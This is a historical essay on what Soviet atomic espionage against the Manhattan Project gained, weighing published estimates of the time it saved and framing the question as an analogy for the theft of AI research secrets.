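# What Soviet atomic espionage gained, and what it implies for the theft of AI research secrets

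## Background: the Soviet bomb, its spies, and the parts of an AI system

Beginning in 1941, Soviet intelligence services tried to obtain the secrets of the atomic bomb from Britain, Canada and the United States. Their chief target was the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the first bombs in partnership with Britain and Canada. At least half a dozen people with access to secret work passed documents, sketches or samples to Moscow. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, which copied the American plutonium design. Historians still disagree about how much later that test would have come without the spies. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face the same question of how much sooner a rival would have a comparable system if it stole their research methods.

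The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about ten years after the discovery of nuclear fission. The United States dropped its bombs on Japan six and a half years after the discovery, and the Soviet test followed four years later (Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001, *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb*).

### Fissile material and implosion

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each round of splitting causes a larger one, the chain reaction grows fast enough to explode. Very few substances, called fissile materials, can sustain this. The ones that matter here are uranium-235 and plutonium. Even with a perfect bomb design, a country can't build a bomb without fissile material.

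There are two ways to get fissile material for a bomb. The first is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and less than one percent uranium-235, which can. These are isotopes, forms of the same element that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in weight, so a plant has to use that difference to separate them. Gaseous diffusion, the process the United States settled on after the war, pumps uranium in the form of a gas through barriers full of microscopic pores. The lighter isotope gets through only slightly more easily, so the plant repeats the step thousands of times.

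The other route makes plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. This requires a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction runs at a controlled rate in an assembly of uranium and a material that slows neutrons down (graphite or heavy water). Some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Chemists then dissolve the uranium, which is now dangerously radioactive, and extract the small amount of plutonium.

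The two materials also led to two kinds of bomb, as Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* explains. A uranium-235 bomb could use a fairly simple mechanism that shoots one piece of the metal into another. Plutonium from a reactor is too unstable for that, because its chain reaction starts early and the bomb fizzles. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, therefore turned to implosion. High explosive surrounds the plutonium and squeezes it from every side at once, until it is dense enough for the chain reaction to run away, and a small source of neutrons called the initiator sets the reaction off at the right moment. The squeeze has to be very even, which was a hard problem in explosives, electrical timing and machining as well as in physics. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium. Trinity, the test explosion in New Mexico in July 1945, used plutonium and implosion, as did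 the Nagasaki bomb and the first Soviet bomb.

### The Soviet program, from prewar physics to 1949

Soviet physicists already had a good knowledge of nuclear physics before they received any stolen papers. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), a study for the United States Air Force Academy, gives the fullest account here. Shamberg, an economist who had spent most of his career in the Soviet Union, drew on the Russian histories and memoirs that appeared after 1991. By 1937, researchers in Leningrad were using Europe's first cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for experiments. In 1939 and 1940, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich worked out and published the conditions for a fission chain reaction. In 1940, Georgi Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. Officials ignored the few scientists who proposed military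 uses, and most physicists thought practical applications were 15 or 20 years away.

The German invasion of June 1941 stopped the research. The institutes moved east, and Igor Kurchatov, the leading figure in Soviet nuclear physics, went to work on protecting ships from magnetic mines.

In September 1941, the Soviet intelligence chief in London told Moscow about a meeting on 16 September at which a British committee heard that a bomb could be ready in two years. Stalin suspected a trick to draw scarce resources away from the war. But the reports accumulated, and in March 1942 Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, had his officials summarize them in a letter to Stalin. Flerov also wrote to Stalin that year. He had noticed that Western physics journals no longer printed anything about fission, and he correctly inferred that the research had become secret. In Shamberg's judgment, Flerov's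 letter did not decide the matter but added to a pile of intelligence reports that pointed the same way.

On 11 February 1943 the State Defense Committee, Stalin's wartime cabinet, founded the Soviet atomic project. Kurchatov became its scientific director and got a new institute in Moscow, Laboratory No. 2. In April 1944 the laboratory employed only 74 people, 25 of them scientists, while the Americans were building whole towns for the same purpose.

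Stalin expanded the bomb program immediately after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he signed a decree that created a Special Committee under Beria with the power to give orders to any ministry. The decree also put Beria in charge of atomic intelligence abroad, so he controlled both the stolen material and the program that was to use it. He also controlled the prison camps. Shamberg reports that about 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, worked on building the plutonium plant in the Urals in 1947 and 1948. Construction of the weapons laboratory at Sarov began in 1946, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Like the other closed nuclear cities, Sarov did not appear on maps.

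The remaining steps followed in this order:

- 25 December 1946: Kurchatov starts F-1, a research reactor in Moscow and the first reactor in Europe, with the help of uranium that Soviet teams had found in Germany.
- June 1948: the first production reactor, built to make plutonium in quantity, reaches full power in the Urals. Breakdowns force a shutdown for major repairs from January to March 1949.
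- February 1949: the chemical plant next to the reactor delivers its first plutonium product.
- Early August 1949: a third plant on the site finishes the plutonium hemispheres for the bomb.
- 29 August 1949: the bomb, RDS-1, explodes at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan.

A second bomb, RDS-2, of Soviet design, followed in September 1951.

### The spies and what each could give

Two rival Soviet services, the KGB and the GRU, ran the spies and told each other little. The GRU was the intelligence arm of the military. The KGB got its name later, but historians use it for the predecessors too. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, recorded in 2017, the American historian John Earl Haynes says the KGB spent years courting Clarence Hiskey, a communist chemist who worked on gaseous diffusion at Columbia University and later moved to the project's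 laboratory in Chicago. Hiskey repeatedly turned its officers away because the GRU had already recruited him and told him to refuse all other contacts.

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had found refuge in Britain, is generally considered the most valuable spy. He volunteered to the GRU in Britain and came under the KGB when the British sent him to America in late 1943. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American program for Congress, traces his postings. During 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, as one of three Britons with complete access to that research. From August 1944 to June 1946 he was at Los Alamos, where he helped develop the implosion bomb and heard early ideas about a hydrogen bomb. He then ran theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, and continued spying. Fuchs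 could describe both the separation of uranium-235 and the design of the plutonium bomb. He knew much less about the reactors that make plutonium, a notable gap because the first Soviet bomb used plutonium.

The Soviets had other spies at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, a physicist who had graduated from Harvard at eighteen, was a junior member of the plutonium bomb effort and offered his services while on leave in the autumn of 1944. David Greenglass was an Army machinist and the brother-in-law of Julius Rosenberg, who ran a network of industrial spies in New York. Greenglass made molds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that direct the blast inward in an implosion bomb, and handed over sketches and written descriptions of them. He later testified that he also supplied a diagram of the whole bomb. Haynes regards the three spies as ideal for the Soviets because a senior scientist, a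 junior scientist and a craftsman described the same device from different positions, which allowed the Soviets to compare their reports.

Oscar Seborer, an electrical engineer in the Army, came to Los Alamos in December 1944 from Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee. He worked in the group that built the firing circuits for the bomb's detonators, according to *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* (Carr, 2020), by the senior historian of the laboratory's classified library. He also helped prepare the Trinity test.

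Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in the joint British and Canadian team in Montreal, was a Soviet source on reactors. He visited the Chicago laboratory three times and understood some of the problems that the Americans had overcome in building their plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Shortly before the war ended, he gave a Soviet officer small laboratory samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233 (another fissile isotope). He also confessed to writing a general report on what he knew about atomic energy. The Joint Committee thought that the report probably helped Moscow more than the samples, which got the headlines.

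Information about the plants came from people lower down. Russell McNutt was a civil engineer at Kellex, the contractor that designed the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Pruitt, writing for History.com, reports that McNutt gave the Soviets the plant's design. Kellex offered to move him to Oak Ridge, where he could have given them more, and the KGB begged him to go, but he had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York and preferred to stay near it.

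George Koval had perhaps the widest physical access of anyone. He was born in Iowa, emigrated to the Soviet Union with his parents, took a chemistry degree in Moscow and returned to the United States in 1940 as a trained GRU officer. The American Army drafted him and, luckily for the GRU, posted him to Oak Ridge in 1944. His job monitoring radiation took him all over the site. In June 1945 he moved to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, where the project made initiators from polonium.

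### How much material there was, and which attributions hold

Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev count about 10,000 pages in all. We can infer little about their use from a page count, but a memorandum that Kurchatov wrote in July 1943 gives a better idea of their contents. He had by then gone through 237 reports on the American work, and Shamberg gives his breakdown by subject. They included 55 on the chemistry of uranium, 61 on two types of reactor, 47 on separating isotopes by diffusion or centrifuge, and 14 on plutonium and neptunium, the element from which plutonium forms. Only 10 were on the design of a bomb, in this case a uranium bomb. So the reports at this stage were overwhelmingly about making fissile material, and the detailed weapon data from Los Alamos came later.

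The memorandum's date, July 1943, also fits poorly with the familiar story. Fuchs had not yet left England, Hall and Greenglass had not yet seen Los Alamos, and Haynes calls 1941 to 1943 barren years for the KGB in America. Most of the 237 reports presumably reached Moscow through Britain, which exchanged information with the Manhattan Project, or through GRU agents. Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that researchers know almost nothing about GRU operations beyond a few fragments, and that some cover names in the intercepted cables remain unidentified.

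The evidence for the KGB's side is far better. It comes from confessions, trials, the Soviet cables that American codebreakers deciphered in the Venona program, and the notes that Vassiliev, a journalist and former KGB officer, copied by hand from KGB files between 1993 and 1996. His *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated* cites an entry of November 1941 from the file that the KGB kept on the bomb under the code name "Enormous". The notes are one man's selection from archives that other historians cannot freely consult, but they agree with the cables on the main names.

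The cases against Fuchs, Greenglass and Nunn May are secure, since all three confessed. The case against Hall is nearly as strong, because the Venona cables identify him and Vassiliev's notes give the same name. He escaped public exposure until the American government released the cables in 1995. The release also discredited the story of "Perseus", a supposed further spy at Los Alamos who appeared in the memoirs of KGB officers. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) concludes that Soviet and then Russian intelligence invented Perseus to protect Hall, who was still alive.

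There is good evidence that Seborer was a spy, but his importance is unknown. In 1955 Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who was the go-between in the case, wrote to an FBI informant inside the American Communist Party that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". According to a 1947 KGB message in Vassiliev's notes, a group that fits the Seborer brothers had hardly done any work, though one member had supplied information from Los Alamos. Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer may have helped the GRU before the KGB took him over, which would reconcile the two accounts, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what he passed. In 2020 the *New York Times* claimed that he had probably known more than the other Los Alamos spies. Carr checked the laboratory's records and rejected the claim, because Seborer knew the firing circuit well but saw little else.

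Russia officially identified Koval as a Soviet agent in 2007, when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous medal. What he achieved is less certain. The Russian Defense Ministry's newspaper reported at the time that the initiator in RDS-1 followed a "recipe" from Koval, but there is no independent confirmation of this, and the ministry had reason to overstate the role of an agent it was honoring. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, makes a more modest claim in Smithsonian Magazine. He says Koval knew that polonium from Oak Ridge played some part in the weapon, and that this helped the Soviets connect the work at Oak Ridge with the work at Los Alamos.

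Two other attributions are uncertain. Shamberg credits the London report of September 1941 to Donald Maclean, a diplomat in the British Foreign Office. Haynes credits the early British reports to John Cairncross, which seems likelier because Cairncross was private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister who chaired the meeting that the report described. The case against Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born reactor physicist who worked in Canada and fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, is based on inference. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ranked him second only to Fuchs in damage done, but admitted that he might have betrayed nothing before he fled. Its 1951 ranking omits Hall, Koval and Seborer, so it covers a different set of spies from the one that historians discuss today.

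### The parts of an AI system

A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its output depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer runs the model on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an immense number of times. Training requires data, compute and methods. The data is mostly text, images and computer code, along with problems whose answers a program or a person can check. Compute is the processing power of thousands of specialized chips in data centers, which developers also need for running the finished model and testing new ideas. A method, or algorithmic insight, is a technique or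 piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run, such as a better way to arrange the function, choose the data or keep a long training run from going wrong. Some methods fit on a page, and others exist mainly as the habits of an experienced team. The trained weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone who copies it and has suitable hardware can run the model without training it again. Someone who copies only a method still has to obtain the data and compute and do the training.

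## Estimates of the time espionage saved

The time espionage saved is the gap between 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and the later date on which it would have done so without the stolen material. The later date cannot be observed, so any figure for the time saved depends on an argument or a guess about it. David Holloway names the years in which he thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without intelligence. Others give only the time saved, from which the date can be worked out. A saving of 18 months, for instance, puts the unaided test at the end of February 1951.

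An estimate also depends on what counts as success. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, calls this the problem of specification. He was discussing Americans who predicted after the war that the Soviets would have a bomb in five years. Some may have meant a working reactor, others a first test, a sizable stockpile or a bomb that could reach the United States. Estimates of what the spies contributed have the same problem, since espionage can help a program build its stockpile two years sooner without bringing its first test forward.

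Estimates also depend on which espionage is assumed not to have happened. Without Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass, the Soviets would have lost the design of the plutonium bomb. Without any atomic espionage from 1941 on, they would also have lost the British reports that helped get their project started and the papers on reactors and isotope separation that Kurchatov read in 1943. In both cases they would still have known that a bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and they could still have read what the American government published about the work behind it. The official American figure and Holloway's measure slightly different things. The congressional committee behind the official figure estimated the contribution of four named men, while Holloway estimated the contribution of all intelligence about the American bomb.

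### Six estimates

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published its figure in April 1951, a little over a year after Fuchs confessed. Holloway's date comes from his book *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article on the book, repeats it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1994) cited "some estimates" without naming them.

Two estimates come from men who helped build the Soviet bomb. Yulii Khariton, the scientific director of the weapons laboratory at Sarov, gave one at age 89 in a newspaper interview (Higgins, *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*). Arkady Brisch, who ran explosives experiments for the project, gave a much lower one in a separate interview. Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), questions whether the spies saved any time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what this history might teach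 AI policy, contrasts his argument with Holloway's.

| Who and when | Time saved | What came sooner | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | At least 18 months | The Soviet atomic energy program as a whole | How far ahead the American project would have been if it had known the same things early in the war |
| Khariton to Higgins, about 1993 | Two or three years | The first test, and the program generally | His own experience of the stolen material and of the Soviet work |
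| Holloway, 1994, in Carnegie Quarterly | 16 to 40 months (a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence) | The first bomb | The strength of Soviet science before and during the project |
| FAS, 1994 | About two years | The work of the Soviet atomic scientists | Unnamed estimates |
| Gordin, 2009, in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* | Possibly none | The first bomb | The labor of checking the stolen data |
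| Brisch, undated | A year at most | The manufacture of the first bomb | The opinion of unnamed "competent scientists" |

Holloway's range runs from 16 months, counting from the test to the beginning of 1951, to 40 months, counting to the end of 1952. Writers usually round this to two or three years, but the Committee's estimate of 18 months also falls within it.

The estimates in the middle of the table are probably not all independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Holloway interviewed many of the leading participants and wrote of what "the best estimates suggest", so his date may rest partly on judgments like Khariton's. The estimates that FAS mentions could be the same ones again.

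### How the Committee reached 18 months

The Committee's staff began with the waste in the American program. Nobody knew during the war which way of separating uranium-235 would work best, so the United States built three plants, each using a different process. Gaseous diffusion, the process Fuchs had worked on, soon replaced the others. A country with his reports could skip the other two processes, and the staff thought it could also avoid many of the mistakes and false leads at Los Alamos and in building reactors.

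They argued that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets learned through espionage by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further along in 1951. They gave the same figure for the Soviet gain. They showed no calculation for either estimate, and they accepted that the Soviets could have ended the American monopoly unaided.

The timing in the comparison is about right, because most of the detailed weapon data reached Moscow just as Stalin was about to expand the program. But the comparison fits poorly in other ways. The United States had the industry to turn a good idea into a plant almost at once, while the Soviet Union was short of nearly everything, including uranium. The Americans in the comparison would also have learned early in the war that a bomb was possible. The Soviets learned that from Hiroshima, like everyone else, so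 some of the 18 months shouldn't be credited to espionage.

The gaseous diffusion example also does not apply to the first Soviet test, because RDS-1 was a plutonium bomb and did not depend on separating uranium-235. A better separation method could have helped the Soviets build up a stockpile later. The Committee was worried about this, and wrote about the Soviet Union's ability to mount an atomic offensive if war came. Its estimate of 18 months is therefore about the strength of the program in 1951, and those who quote it as the delay to the first test are misinterpreting it.

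The staff knew nothing of Hall or Seborer, which suggests that their figure is too low, but both men were at Los Alamos, where Fuchs had already given away the essentials. Hall mainly added a second copy of the implosion design. The figure could also be too high, because the staff speculated that Pontecorvo had supplied the reactor secrets that Fuchs lacked. But such secrets reached Moscow by other routes. Kurchatov had dozens of reports on reactors by July 1943, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* mentions plutonium data from an unidentified spy. The Committee may therefore have misidentified the sources but still been roughly right about what the Soviets knew.

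### Holloway's date and Gordin's doubt

Holloway bases his argument on the Soviets' own abilities. They had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, competent engineers and their own prewar work on chain reactions. He says the same ability let them make good use of what the spies sent. None of this shows why the date should be 1951 or 1952 rather than slightly earlier or later. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* seems fair in describing the date as a subjective guess and giving it a small amount of deference because Holloway had made the most thorough study of the program in English.

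His figure is for the time espionage actually saved, which he thought was less than it could have saved. The Soviet leaders paid too little attention to the intelligence they received during the war. A KGB officer quoted in Carnegie Quarterly recalled that Beria, like Stalin, suspected a trick. If Beria and Stalin had believed their spies in 1943, the same papers might have saved considerably more time.

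While the project was under way, Kurchatov wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official, that the intelligence had allowed it to bypass many laborious stages of the work and had pointed to new ways of solving its problems. His letter is good evidence that the intelligence saved work, because he had seen the material and wrote long before anyone was arguing over credit for the bomb. But the letter doesn't show whether the bomb was finished sooner as a result, since a different part of the project may have held up the finish.

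Gordin thinks the effort that the Soviets put into checking and adapting what they had stolen may have used up the time that the theft saved. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. Gordin does concede that the Soviets "surely saved much uncertainty", and reducing uncertainty can save time on average. Suppose, for illustration, that an unaided program had an even chance of testing a working bomb in August 1949 and an even chance of a design failure that set it back three years. A stolen design that rules out the failure saves nothing in the first case and three years in the second, or a year and a half on average. So even if the Soviets might have managed 1949 on their own, the spies could still have brought the expected date forward.

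Certainty about the date also had political value. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev argue that Stalin agreed to support the North Korean invasion of the South in 1950, after refusing in 1948, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would keep the Americans out. However, Khariton suggested to Higgins that a plutonium shortage left Moscow without a single bomb between the first test and the second. If so, by 1950 Stalin had gained an early test and the reputation that went with it, but no bomb he could use.

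Gordin gets some support from a comparison in *Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish, 1996), a report on a conference of Soviet bomb veterans near Moscow in May 1996. Thomas Reed had designed nuclear weapons, and Arnold Kramish had been a physicist on the Manhattan Project. They point out that the Soviets took 32 months to get from their first chain reaction, in the F-1 reactor, to their first test, and that the Americans had taken 31. The Soviets were no faster over this period even though they had the American design. The design may still have helped, because a poorer country recovering from invasion might have needed much longer without it, and the spies may also have saved time before F-1 started. But the comparison is evidence against a large saving in the last three years of the project, when the bomb design should have helped most.

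### Physicists and intelligence veterans

The Soviet authorities had always maintained that their scientists built the bomb without help from intelligence. After the Soviet Union collapsed, former KGB officers began to claim credit for it. Khariton and Yuri Smirnov, a younger weapons designer who had turned to nuclear history, responded in 1993 with *The Khariton version*, which rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for the first bomb. In a lecture summarized in *Soviet scientists speak out*, they pointed to the work of Soviet nuclear physicists before 1941. *Dividing the glory of the fathers*, also from 1993, presented unpublished material from Colonel Vladimir Barkovsky, an intelligence veteran, but supported neither side. Shamberg also complained of publications that presented KGB spies as the fathers of the bomb.

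Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, calls the dispute bitter and says it went beyond institutional rivalry. For many Russians, the question was whether their scientists had made a real contribution or whether Russia was condemned to a backwardness it could overcome only by stealing and borrowing. Both sides had reasons to shade their estimates, so one would expect the physicists to give low figures for the time saved and the intelligence officers to give high ones.

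Some of the leading figures did the opposite. Khariton had spent his life on Soviet weapons and was angry about the KGB's boasts, yet he told Higgins that the stolen material brought the test forward by two or three years. He called Fuchs a great man and regretted never having been able to thank him. Barkovsky, a wartime case officer in London, had helped to obtain the 1941 British report that concluded a bomb was feasible. According to Reed and Kramish, he told the Dubna conference that intelligence had saved time, but also that the meeting "debunks the theory that espionage had the most important role". The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* reported that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service also acknowledged the use of stolen information, but one of the service's senior officials insisted that Soviet physicists had done most of the work.

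These statements deserve extra weight because each speaker made a concession against his own side's interests. They are also compatible, because physicists who deserve credit for nearly all the work on the bomb could still have finished it two years sooner with the help of a few hundred pages from Los Alamos.

Many other participants could not judge how much espionage had helped. Many speakers at Dubna said they had not benefited from foreign intelligence, but Reed and Kramish ask how they would know. The stolen papers went to one or two people, who looked like geniuses to their subordinates because they always guessed right. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars and let them do the work. A physicist who solved a problem by following one of these hints would honestly remember solving it himself.

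That is a reason to be careful with Brisch's figure of a year at most. He attributes it to "many competent scientists" but names none of them. He adds that Fuchs later claimed only to have helped the Soviets avoid errors and dead ends. Brisch's figure is also narrower than Khariton's, since it covers only the manufacture of the first bomb, work that Brisch knew at first hand. By his account, none of the researchers at Sarov had experience with explosives or with processes that last a millionth of a second. They had to devise their own instruments, and their early experiments included several unplanned explosions. Someone who had done this work would naturally think that a set of sketches had left most of the job undone. Even so, Brisch says that they built the American design to gain time.

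Khariton is the better witness for the program as a whole, because he saw the sketches, knew the Soviet alternative and was in charge of turning one of these designs into a bomb. But he was speaking almost half a century later, and like anyone else, he could only estimate how long the program would have taken without Fuchs.

Stolen material may have slowed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, which the KGB veterans also claimed credit for. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for such a weapon, and Holloway reports that this information first got Soviet scientists interested in the subject. The main idea, a design by the physicist Edward Teller, didn't work, but Soviet scientists kept trying to build a practical bomb from it until early 1954, years after the Americans had found a better approach. Their first hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953, used a different design of their own. The intelligence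 may have made them start sooner, so its net effect is hard to judge, but a stolen idea doesn't necessarily save time.

### The second Soviet bomb

RDS-2, which the Soviets tested on 24 September 1951, is the closest there is to physical evidence of what they could do without copying. Reed and Kramish report that it had half the diameter and two-thirds the weight of RDS-1, the Soviet copy of the 1945 American bomb. It also used considerably less fissile material and produced twice the explosive yield. Soviet designers had therefore surpassed the American design two years after their first test.

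Soviet physicists might have built a bomb of their own design earlier if they had been free to. Khariton told Higgins that he and his colleagues were already working on one when the American sketches arrived in 1945, and that the physicists who saw the sketches argued over what to do with them. They were reluctant to switch. Hiroshima and Nagasaki ended the argument by showing that the American plan worked. According to Gordin, Stalin preferred it as the fastest and most reliable route. The best-known opponent was Peter Kapitsa, perhaps the greatest Soviet physicist of the time, who lost his institute soon after writing to Stalin in November 1945 that the American way was very long and expensive and that the Soviets should find their own.

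Fear had a lot to do with the choice. The people in charge expected to be executed if the first test failed, and Khariton assumed that a second team, hidden from his own, was ready to replace them. A proven design was therefore worth having even if it was no quicker to build. This fits Gordin's view that the Soviets mainly gained certainty from the theft.

Espionage probably saved less than the almost 25 months between the test of the copied bomb and the test of the Soviet design, RDS-2, in September 1951. Copying had taken priority over the Soviet design, and RDS-2 was better than a first bomb needed to be. A team with nothing to copy could have settled for a cruder bomb and tested it sooner.

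The estimate may also be too short. RDS-2 benefited from everything the designers had learned by building and testing RDS-1, including the confidence that implosion works. They had learned about implosion partly from stolen material, including the key information on the method, which Fuchs supplied. So although RDS-2 was a Soviet design, the Soviets did not arrive at it independently of the spies.

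The sources disagree about when the Soviet designers began work on their own weapon. Reed and Kramish say they started after finishing RDS-1, whereas Khariton and Brisch both say that a Soviet design existed before then. If Reed and Kramish are right, an experienced team needed only two years to produce a much better bomb. That would make it more plausible that a less experienced team, starting in 1946, could have had some kind of working design by the time the plutonium was ready in the summer of 1949. Whether it could have depends largely on how long the Soviets would have needed to think of implosion and trust it, which we cannot learn from RDS-2.

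### Western forecasts as a baseline

Forecasts that well-informed people made at the time offer another way to estimate when the Soviet Union would have had the bomb without espionage. All the forecasts below come from Gordin's account except for the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman. The last column shows how much time the spies would have saved if each forecast had correctly predicted that date.

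| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Implied saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | Up to 10 years | Up to 6 years |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | About 2 years |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 11 to 16 years |
| Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | About 2 years |
| Arthur Compton, wartime head of the Chicago laboratory | 1948 | 4 years at least | About 3 years or more |
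| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 10 months, or nearly 4 years |

Gordin says that none of these forecasts explicitly took Soviet espionage into account, and that even Groves, who knew the most about it, seems not to have considered it. In that respect they are suitable for calculating the time espionage saved. They were forecasts of a program without spies, although the forecasters did not think of them that way.

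The forecasters also got other things wrong. Groves thought little of Soviet scientists and engineers, and he did not believe that a ruined economy could build a nuclear industry. He also knew, as most people did not, that the Western allies had secured almost all the known uranium. Gordin says that the obstacles Groves foresaw were real and did slow the Soviets down. But Groves did not anticipate Stalin's willingness to force the entire economy toward the bomb, strip Eastern Europe of industrial plant and leave the civilian population in poverty. This willingness and espionage both helped the bomb arrive early, so subtracting the real date from Groves's forecast attributes the effects of both to espionage. The remark in the foreword to Shamberg that the test came at least five years too early for Western comfort has the same problem, because it describes how surprised the West was.

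The CIA based its estimate on little information about the Soviet program. Its analysts admitted that they could not determine how far the project had got, and they projected its progress from American, British and Canadian experience. The Army, the Air Force, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed with the estimate. The analysts had heard that slow progress was causing serious worry at the very top of the Soviet government in mid-1947, and this report may have encouraged them to expect a late date. The Soviets tested their bomb thirteen months after the analysts called mid-1950 the earliest remotely possible date.

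Seitz and Bethe's estimate comes closest to a usable baseline. They considered a country's motives, scientific talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium, and arrived at about 1951, the early end of Holloway's range. Many of the American project's physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and respected them. But Gordin warns against reading much into the accuracy of their forecast. They underestimated the industrial obstacles and didn't foresee how Stalin would overcome them, so the two errors partly cancelled out. Almost everyone also predicted five years, both in 1945 and in 1948, even though that meant a later date each time, so the estimate isn't strong evidence for 1951.

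### What Hiroshima and the Smyth Report gave away

Some of what the Soviets learned from America was public. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that atomic bombs work, which Higgins, in his account of the interview with Khariton, calls the most important secret of all. It also prompted Stalin to expand the program. Fuchs had reported the American test and the plan to use the bomb on Japan in advance, but his report had not led Stalin to do so. The jump in effort after August 1945 would presumably have happened without spies.

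A few days later, on 11 August 1945, the United States government published much more when it released an account of the Manhattan Project that Groves had authorized the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, officials thought that citizens of a democracy should know about so important a matter and that the Soviets would get most of the information anyway. They also wanted to show tens of thousands of former employees exactly what they could talk about. Groves made sure the report left out the most technical secrets. His critics objected that even a general outline would save a rival time, and Gordin thinks that in the late 1940s they were more right than wrong.

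The Smyth Report revealed the size of the American effort and which approaches had been worth pursuing. According to Gordin, the Soviets used it as a general guide to isotope separation, a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers whom the project drafted. Reed and Kramish say the Soviets had printed tens of thousands of copies in Russian by the end of 1945. The stolen papers could not be used this widely because Beria let only a few people see them, while anyone could read Smyth. Liya Sokhina, a chemist who extracted plutonium at the plant in the Urals, told the Dubna conference that both the report and the stolen papers had helped.

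This limits what the spies can have contributed. In early 1943 they sent detailed information on plutonium, which soon became the preferred route to a Soviet bomb. Without that information Kurchatov might have chosen differently, but he could have read the outline of the American program in the Smyth report in August 1945, just as the money and labor arrived. Before then he had only a small laboratory to put the information to use. Espionage therefore gave the Soviets a head start on the broad choices, but during a period when they were doing little work on the bomb.

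Fuchs supplied details that the Smyth Report did not, including a sketch of the bomb with its components and dimensions. Kurchatov also received an intelligence warning about xenon poisoning, in which fission products absorb so many neutrons that they can shut a reactor down. Such information could prevent a long delay late in the project, when the Soviets had plants and reactors ready and each month mattered.

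Espionage seems most likely to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years, assuming it would still have had the public information, but this estimate is very uncertain in both directions. A saving of three years would require that, without espionage, Soviet physicists would have been slow to find implosion or would have failed at least once with it. For the saving to be close to zero, they would have needed a reliable design of their own by the summer of 1949, and the men in charge weren't willing to count on that because their lives depended on the result.

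## Uranium and plutonium: what the spies could not supply

The first Soviet bomb needed a working design and about six kilograms of plutonium. Separate teams worked on the design and the plutonium at the same time, so the date of the test depended on whichever took longer. Espionage could bring the test forward only by speeding up the slower of the two.

A project's critical path is the chain of steps that sets its finishing date. Shortening any other step saves no time. The Soviet program had a design chain, which ran from theory through experiments with explosives to a finished assembly, and a material chain, which began with finding and mining uranium ore. Chemists then had to refine the ore into very pure metal, engineers had to build a reactor and run it for months, and a chemical plant had to extract the plutonium before metalworkers could shape it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy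 also divided the Soviet task into design and material.

### An example with invented dates

Suppose a country's physicists, working alone, would finish a bomb design in January 1960, but a design stolen by its spies moves that date to January 1958. How much sooner the country gets a bomb depends on when its plutonium is ready.

| Plutonium ready | Bomb without the theft | Bomb with the stolen design | Time saved |
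|---|---|---|---|
| June 1957 | January 1960 | January 1958 | 2 years |
| September 1959 | January 1960 | September 1959 | 4 months |
| June 1961 | June 1961 | June 1961 | None |

A bomb can be ready only when both its design and its plutonium are ready. For a given plutonium date, a stolen design therefore saves time only if the country's own design would have been finished after the plutonium. The time saved is then the gap between the date the country would have finished its own design and the date it has both the stolen design and the plutonium.

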